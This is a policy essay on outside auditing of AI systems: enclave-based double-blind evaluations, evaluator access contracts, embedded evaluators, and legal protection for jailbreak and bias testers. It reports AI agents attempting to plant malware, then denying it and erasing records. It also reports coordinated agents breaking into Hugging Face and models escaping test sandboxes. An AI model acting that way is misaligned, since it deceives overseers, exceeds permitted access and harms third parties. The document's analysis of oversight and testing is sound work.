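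Privacy risks usually fall on people other than the company or the auditor. Job applicants didn't agree to let a stranger read about their health or ethnicity, and better security at the auditor's office doesn't change that. Some projects avoid the problem by letting auditors query data without seeing it. EleutherAI, a research group, has shown with the nonprofit OpenMined how outsiders could query a private training dataset this way. xD's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, a US government demonstration, uses cryptography to measure a model's performance by group when the model's owner has no direct access to the sensitive data.

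### The AVERI–Google pilot

Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret from developers. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and its next model may score well because it has already seen them. An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary query service has to send it the questions. The evaluator could instead run the test on its own copy of the model's weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator frontier weights to protect a test.

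In the summer of 2026 Google tried a way around this with AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had processed, taken from a reserve set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

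Both tests took place inside a secure enclave, which is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software running on them. The procedure, as Trask and colleagues describe it, was designed to work as follows:

1. Someone starts the enclave. This party can switch it off but gets no other special power.
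2. The evaluator and the developer each check the fingerprint, to make sure that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. Each submits its code, and can hide sensitive parts. The hidden parts may use only approved functions that have no way to send data out.
4. Both approve the code. The enclave then runs the encrypted questions through the model and releases the results to whomever the parties have chosen.

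Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. It gave Google a confidential report and took no payment, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how the model performed.

### How secret the test was

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written on Google's behalf, states that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenMined, which made the software that coordinated the test, makes the same claim in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. According to the more cautious technical report, AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code or confirm that it used only approved functions, because some of the code was too difficult to rewrite with open components. AVERI knew this when it went ahead with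 the test.

Google's own services also signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint, and outsiders couldn't fully reproduce one layer of the software to verify it. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which wasn't supposed to see the questions. Nothing suggests that Google looked, but AVERI had to trust it more than the phrase "cannot see" implies. Running the test on another company's cloud would partly solve this problem, but Google would then have to send its weights there.

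The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, because both sides now had confidential material to protect. The earlier trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset. But Flash-Lite was the cheapest and fastest model in its family, already a year old, and small enough to run on one processor. The largest models need many processors, and Trask and colleagues describe running a model securely across them as the next step. They say the main cost was in legal agreements and code review, not computing.

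### Whether the method suits both kinds of audit

The enclave is attractive for capability tests because a government could use it to test a model with classified questions about weapons without showing them to the developer. However, the pilot tested whether a model gives harmful answers, not what it could do without its safeguards. Google could put a helpful-only version in the enclave, and an evaluator could in principle submit code for fine-tuning. But experts who probe a model change their approach after every answer, and the work would be very slow if both sides had to approve each new piece of code.

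An enclave could solve a problem that New York's bias auditors often faced. Suppose a vendor has 700 applicants' scores and an employer has a record of their sex, but neither will show its data to the other. The enclave could match the two sets and release only the selection rates, 30 per cent for men and 22 per cent for women. OpenMined's technology has already been used outside frontier testing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a project on social media recommendation algorithms as well as the 2024 trial.

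The calculation is the easy part of a bias audit. An auditor who can't look at the records will find it harder to notice duplicate applications, missing answers and rows that a client has quietly left out. Results for very small groups can also expose individuals. If only one Native American woman applied, her group's selection rate would reveal whether the software had rejected her. Many employers already resent paying for a spreadsheet calculation, so they are unlikely to welcome weeks of code review.

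An enclave could also help when a company has one version of a system audited and then sells another, a problem common to both kinds of audit. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, that lets users verify that they are using the model that passed the audit. A hospital could check the model behind its chatbot this way, and an employer could check a résumé ranker. But this check wouldn't show whether the auditor had tested the cut-off the employer planned to use.

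## Access by agreement: from hiring vendors to embedded evaluators

AVERI could test Gemini only because Google agreed. Most outside testing of frontier models also depends on the developer's agreement, as did some early audits of hiring software.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, often from recorded video interviews. In 2020, while critics were attacking its use of facial analysis, it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. ORCAA examined ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, relying mainly on interviews and HireVue's own documentation.

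In January 2021 HireVue announced the result of ORCAA's audit and its own decision to drop facial analysis. Its press release quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and wrote in Fast Company that it didn't show all of HireVue's assessments to be unbiased. He said the audit had covered one use and had left out the features people had criticised, facial analysis and predictions of employees' performance. Readers also had to accept HireVue's terms to download the report.

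ORCAA may have answered its question correctly, but HireVue had a large say in choosing that question. A company that grants access can choose the auditor, the product and the evidence, and then summarise the findings in its own press release. It can also offer generous access, as pymetrics did when it gave its auditors source code, but nobody can require it to.

### The first frontier agreements

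The nonprofit METR began as the team at the Alignment Research Center that examined GPT-4. Some people thought it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, so it later published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally promised that its findings would affect a release. It also hadn't fine-tuned GPT-4 or tested the version that OpenAI launched.

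Some developers saw little point in outside testing. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes an anonymous employee of one laboratory, who said that outsiders were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. One remark is weak evidence of what the industry thought, but the employee could well have been right about speed. The problem is that the company alone decided whether outside testing was worth the delay.

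By 2025 outside testing was more regular. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and others, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. METR lists 15 evaluation reports in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' permission.

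### What the contracts say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. By default, assessors get models that OpenAI intends to release. When a test requires more, they may get versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought. For GPT-5, testers working on biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards.

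Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. But under the contract excerpts, anything an assessor produces with an unreleased model is confidential. If an assessor found that an early version of a model deceived its testers, and OpenAI retrained the model before launch, the assessor couldn't report the finding without OpenAI's consent, because the deceptive version was never released. One excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets.

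The terms of the contract are also confidential, so the public knows only what OpenAI has chosen to publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This is sensible protection against leaks, but it also means that outsiders might never hear of a test that a developer cut short.

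In practice, OpenAI has allowed assessors to publish a good deal. METR's report on GPT-5 appeared on 7 August 2025, six days after METR sent the company an interim version. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions. Readers can't check that, but METR has less reason than most to distort its account because it takes no payment for these evaluations, though it does accept access and free use of the models. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the result.

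Apollo Research also tests models before release. Its *Scheming research* records a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier versions of it for deception and sabotage.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded, but they too need the developers' permission. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement did not include the full terms, leaving unclear how long before a launch the testers would get a model or what they could publish if a company objected.

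The timing of access may become more predictable in the United States. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers, an executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a framework for up to 30 days of access before release, though the framework will be voluntary.

The British institute has published findings that embarrass developers. *Policy Pulse* summarises the institute's report on test runs of seven frontier models, in which agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked real internet targets without authorisation. One agent spent a long time trying to add malware to a real open-source project, then denied it, erased the record and used a fake account to vouch for its own code. So developers can tolerate bad publicity, at least from a government they may not want to offend.

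### Six days inside OpenAI

Access by agreement let METR discover facts about the Hugging Face attack that nobody could have found by querying a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its internal records. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

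The investigators had little time, though. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The inquiry is good evidence that the agents under investigation coordinated on a large scale, but weaker evidence about anything that took careful reading.

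METR had negotiated broader access earlier in the year for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their chains of thought and review unpublished evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could decide which of its secrets METR might disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public version. This arrangement is better than giving companies a general right of approval, but a company could still weaken an unwelcome conclusion by refusing to let METR publish the evidence for it.

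### Anthropic suspends outside cyber tests

A developer can also withdraw access. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, along with its own cyber testing and some riskier training. *Policy Pulse* points out that Anthropic announced the suspension in the same week that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", so one developer was restricting outside testing as the need for it grew.

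Anthropic had a good reason for the suspension. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so outside tests were themselves a danger. Under the new conditions, testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must work in a hardened environment with no internet access by default. Anthropic also added a filter to block escape attempts and commissioned a review from METR. The conditions seem reasonable, but Anthropic set them alone, and a tester who thought the suspension too long or the new environment too restrictive would have had no one to appeal to.

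### The September promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access".

In July, Apollo Research argued for looking beyond the final version of a model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds a recent example: the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use.

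Anthropic said it would start with staff from Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, and would pay for them directly. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trying "elements" of embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI began to write its own standards. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication.

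More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month asking for stricter terms, Jefferson Public Radio reported. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and meaningfully reduce their conflicts of interest. They also said companies should admit several groups and give them all the same access as in-house safety employees. Equal access would make it harder for a company to reward its most lenient evaluator, and if two groups with the same evidence reached different conclusions, readers would have reason to ask why.

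On 29 September President Trump presented technology executives at the White House with a one-page accord that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and CNBC noted that questions of funding, access and reporting remained open. A company could plausibly satisfy this provision by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies.

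### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators looking into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said in a statement that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that The Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside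 safety organisation.

The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

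OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the researchers gave METR material that the company hadn't agreed to share, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint. But the effect on evaluators may be much the same either way. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to a visitor from METR, and evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records to ask for.

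### The contracts signed in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. The table summarises the terms that the company and the assessors have made public.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' controls | Selected models, code, data and training records; approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
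| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, training records and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Six weeks on site |
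| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo has published the most detail. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says an essential part of the deal is Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

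Employees' statements are harder for Apollo to use. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a partial veto over testimony that no document supports, which may be the testimony an outsider most needs.

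Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in the announcement where OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee has.

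Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily letting in credible organisations but concludes that the contracts don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues about approved subjects would not have ordinary employee access. The contracts also fall short of the September letter, since the four assessors have different terms and OpenAI can redact at least Apollo's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include conflict-of-interest rules on disclosure and cooling-off periods.

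Goodfire's role looks closest to ordinary contract work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests independence, but an auditor would be in an awkward position if its client might bid again.

### Invitation or legal right

Agreements are fast. OpenAI went from a promise to signed contracts in about nine weeks, whereas Illinois's audit requirement, which became law in July, doesn't begin until 2028. Agreements can also give evaluators more access than some laws do. METR will see versions of a model from partway through training, which Illinois doesn't guarantee its auditors.

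Cooperation may improve assessments. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a law. Assessors then find it harder to get the support they need to change anything important. New York City's hiring audits fit that description well.

But voluntary access can make evaluators timid. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the state's auditor laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". An evaluator with a legal right to return would have less to fear. Bauer-Kahan also worries that companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

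A legal right can also give deep access, as the European Commission's powers over model developers show. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a court to order the company to produce internal records, including ones it would never have offered to an invited assessor. Lawsuits are slow, though, and usually come after something has gone wrong.

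The stronger case is for a law that sets a minimum and leaves companies free to agree to more. It could guarantee evaluators enough access to test a developer's main safety claims, forbid redactions that only protect the developer's reputation, and send disputes to someone other than the developer. OpenAI has already accepted that limit on redactions in its contract with Apollo. Legislators could copy the best terms from the November contracts once the assessors have reported how well those terms worked.

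### Whether any agreement covers discrimination

HireVue and pymetrics agreed to audits about bias, so agreements can cover more than catastrophic risks. The frontier agreements mostly cover risks other than bias. OpenAI's 2025 account lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as the main areas for independent evaluation. For mental health, OpenAI relies on groups of doctors and other experts who advise the company but don't audit it. The November assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Transluce's interest in manipulation comes closest to a harm that users might already suffer, and Faculty's brief to check whether Claude acts in line with human values could include discrimination if Anthropic and Faculty wanted it to.

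The government institutes have also moved away from work on bias. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Anyone with an account can run simple bias tests on a chatbot, such as giving it matched résumés, though the company's terms of use may restrict such testing. An agreement could add access to intermediate versions of a model, which could show whether a bias came from the original training data or appeared later, when the developer trained the model on human ratings. Apollo and METR will have that kind of access to some of OpenAI's models, but to study subversion and loss of control.

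## Legal protection for outside testers

Anyone with a chatbot account can test the chatbot for bias or try to get round its safeguards. But testers the company hasn't invited have no contract that permits the work. In the United States, they could be charged or sued under computer-misuse law, sued under copyright law or for breaking the terms of service, or lose their accounts. A liability shield for audited companies wouldn't protect these testers, and the EU's vetted data access helps only researchers a regulator has approved.

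### What an uninvited tester risks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute that worried Sandvig and colleagues in 2014, bars people from accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue.

Copyright law adds a separate ban. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to get round the technical locks that restrict access to copyrighted works (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Congress passed the act to protect copyright owners as their work went digital, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban can affect people who only want to study how a program behaves.

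Losing an account is the more common risk. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading developers' terms prohibited jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". It gave no refunds, so the suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars. A ban could also cover the user's email address and credit card.

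According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of these consequences leads researchers to choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts. Many prefer to attack models they can download, because they have no account to lose. The evidence is thin, since it comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. It also leaves out anyone too worried to start testing, so it may understate the problem.

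Companies sometimes describe testing as hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

### Sandvig v. Barr

In 2016 Christian Sandvig, lead author of the 2014 paper, sued the US government with three other researchers and a journalism nonprofit. By the time the court ruled, only Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, both computer scientists at Northeastern University, still had a claim before the court. Wilson later audited pymetrics with the company's help.

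Wilson and Mislove wanted to test whether race, gender or age affected how job sites ranked candidates. They planned to post fictitious jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster and create fictitious job seekers to apply the test to. They would label each posting and profile as fake so that real users didn't waste their time. But the sites' terms of service prohibited false information or fake accounts. The researchers asked a court to rule that the First Amendment protected their work from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

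The government replied that they had no real reason to fear prosecution. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that he didn't expect such a case but that it wasn't "impossible".

In March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. Judge John Bates held that people access a computer without authorization only when they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password prompt, that checks whether they have the right to enter. Wilson and Mislove would log in to accounts they had created and pay any fees, so they wouldn't bypass such a gate.

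Bates had practical reasons for reading the law this way. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning that they might be committing a crime. If breaking them were criminal, website owners could also, in effect, decide what counts as a crime on their sites.

Bates found that the researchers' plans weren't criminal, so he dismissed the case without deciding their claim that the First Amendment protected them. If Congress rewrote the Act to cover fake profiles, the researchers would have to sue again. Bates also noted that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law.

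The ruling also left open whether a company can withdraw its permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, as Facebook did to the New York University researchers. Nor did it settle whether a tester may use false or borrowed business details to get into the employer-only parts of a site, which Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder. The law firm ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* (2020) adds that the ruling doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

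In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in Van Buren v. United States. The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* interprets the decision to mean that breaking a website's terms can't alone create criminal or civil liability under the Act. The ACLU brought the Sandvig case, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the decision. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract or policy, rather than a technical barrier, could make access unauthorised.

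Bates's reasoning would clearly help someone who submits matched résumés to a chatbot through an ordinary account. It might also help someone who jailbreaks the chatbot, because a safety filter checks users' requests rather than their identity. But Longpre and colleagues warn that the law on jailbreaking is complicated. A tester who opens a new account after the company bans the old one is in a weaker legal position, much like someone who ignores a cease-and-desist letter.

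Tests of hacking ability carry a further risk because they can affect other people's computers. Suppose a tester gives an AI agent internet access and it breaks into a hospital's network. The agent has bypassed a real access control, and the model's developer can't give permission on the hospital's behalf.

### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that its prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. A résumé ranker's bias against women is not a security flaw in this sense. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the definition to apply it to other research on AI.

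Another part of the announcement does give bias testers some protection. It says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites isn't enough by itself to justify federal charges. This protection covers most of what Wilson and Mislove had planned. Capability testing only partly fits the definition of security research. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards looks like a vulnerability, but a model that answers ordinary questions about virology has no obvious security flaw, even if the answers are dangerous.

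The policy guides only federal prosecutors. A company can still sue, and the Department can revise the policy. In the Sandvig case, Bates refused to treat the Department's earlier, non-binding statements as proof that the researchers were safe from prosecution.

Britain may follow a similar path. *Policy Pulse* reported in September 2026 that the House of Lords had yet to debate an amendment that would only require ministers to report, within a year, on whether good-faith security researchers need a defence under the Computer Misuse Act. The amendment also mentions vulnerability testers and threat-intelligence practitioners, but not people who test for discrimination.

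### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions to Section 1201. One already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). They wanted to study bias and other harmful outputs, such as sexually explicit material. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) lists academics, the Hacking Policy Council and HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, among the supporters.

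Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Library of Congress accepted her advice. She found that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201, as quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to Levy in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. Perlmutter accepted that AI's trustworthiness was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it.

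The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It would have supported one modelled on the exemption for security research.

Perlmutter was surely right about account suspensions. Midjourney didn't need copyright law to suspend Southen and could have done so even with an exemption in force. But a company's lawyers can also send a suspended researcher a threatening letter, and an exemption would have removed one of the threats they could make. Her reasoning may reassure some researchers, since it implies that Section 1201 isn't the main obstacle to their work, but it wouldn't stop a company from arguing otherwise in court.

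An exemption would have had limits anyway. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that the exemption process can permit circumvention but not trafficking in tools for it. A researcher with an exemption could break a technical lock but might not be allowed to distribute the program that broke it, which would make the test harder for other researchers to repeat.

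The next round is under way, and on 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The one left out covers the repair of medical devices, so the exemption for security research should last until October 2030.

The Office has also sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. It is unclear from the Office's overview whether any of the classes concerns AI research. If none does, researchers will probably have to wait for the following round, three years later.

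### A legal safe harbor and a technical one

Perlmutter's reasoning suggests that AI developers could do more for testers than a copyright exemption would. Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere had proposed in March 2024 that developers make two voluntary commitments.

In a legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's published rules. It agrees to treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under Section 1201, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer makes it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers must test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users or reading their data, and report flaws promptly.

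How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends heavily on who judges their good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for traditional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who embarrassed either company therefore had to rely on its goodwill. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to justify their conduct to a court instead.

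The technical safe harbor deals with account suspensions, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent. A developer could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access that the developer can trace. The approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the developer could keep control of approvals but let anyone it suspends appeal. It would have to decide by a deadline, give its reasons and reinstate those who acted in good faith.

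Independent approval is the better option if the developer doesn't choose the approvers. Otherwise the developer could exclude its harshest critics. An appeal is easier to set up, and it suits people like Southen, who might not belong to an organisation that could vouch for them. But if a decision takes two months, the company may have replaced the model by then.

Neither commitment protects testers from prosecution. Some countries make it illegal to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them, and a company can't waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments issue guidance or pass laws to cover such tests.

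### What companies have done since

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought the scope remained ambiguous. The safe harbor probably covers a university researcher who jailbreaks ChatGPT, but it may not cover a journalist who submits matched résumés to it, since that work is neither academic nor obviously about safety.

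Developers have since moved towards choosing who can test their models' hacking abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to users vetted through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and Google limited Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to "trusted defenders". *Policy Pulse* reported that neither company had published its admission criteria, and complained that such restrictions shut out independent researchers and volunteers who maintain software.

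Restricting access to these models is defensible, because criminals want to use them too. But vetting is nearly the opposite of a safe harbor, which protects anyone who follows certain rules. A vetting programme admits only people the company has approved, and the company might not tell the others why it refused them.

### Whether bad actors would claim protection

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would use it. Someone caught seeking instructions for a nerve agent could claim to have been doing research.

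Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct rather than what they called themselves. Someone who kept the instructions and never reported the flaw would break the rules and lose the protection. Anything already illegal would stay illegal. They also argue that the present rules deter the wrong people, because researchers care about keeping their accounts and obeying the terms, while criminals mostly don't.

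This is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can look at the researcher's notes, reports and publications afterward and decide whether the claim of good faith is believable. It is less convincing for account closures, because a developer has to decide while the conversation is still going on. If it leaves an account open because the user might be a researcher, a real attacker could get the rest of the recipe.

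Developers could reduce this danger by suspending first and reviewing quickly, or by requiring advance approval for the most dangerous subjects. An honest toxicologist would lose some time, but the delay seems acceptable. Bias testing hardly raises this problem. A thousand matched résumés might look like spam, but nobody could use the answers to hurt anyone, so a developer has little reason to require advance approval.

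### When to publish

The two purposes conflict most over publication. If researchers find that a résumé ranker marks women down, publishing everything helps employers who are about to buy the tool and the women it rejected, who may not know that software assessed them. But publishing a prompt that makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen shows everyone else how to get the same explanation.

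The standard compromise in computer security is for the researcher to report the flaw to the company and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company can fix it. Longpre and colleagues apply this rule to every kind of flaw in their draft commitments, though they note that disclosure policies typically add stricter conditions for the most dangerous ones.

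For a biased tool, 90 days' notice before publication may be too long. If employers use the tool on 1,000 applicants a week, it will assess almost 13,000 more people before the problem becomes public. Advance notice also gives the vendor time to fix only the researcher's test cases. But researchers can make mistakes, so giving the vendor a week or two to point them out seems fair.

The 90 days in Longpre and colleagues' rule may be too short for a dangerous capability. The same prompt may work on other companies' models, which the rule doesn't directly address. If one of those models is available to download, its developer can't fix the copies people already have. A better rule would let the researcher publish that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but would keep the prompt confidential for as long as it works.

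| | Bias in a hiring tool | A prompt that gets help with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should hear first | The vendor, briefly, to check for errors | Every developer whose model may be affected, and a government body |
| When to publish | Within a few weeks, fixed or not | After a fix, or sooner without the details |
| What to publish | Methods, test cases and results | The type of danger and how the company responded |
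| What to withhold | Applicants' personal data | The prompt and the model's answers |

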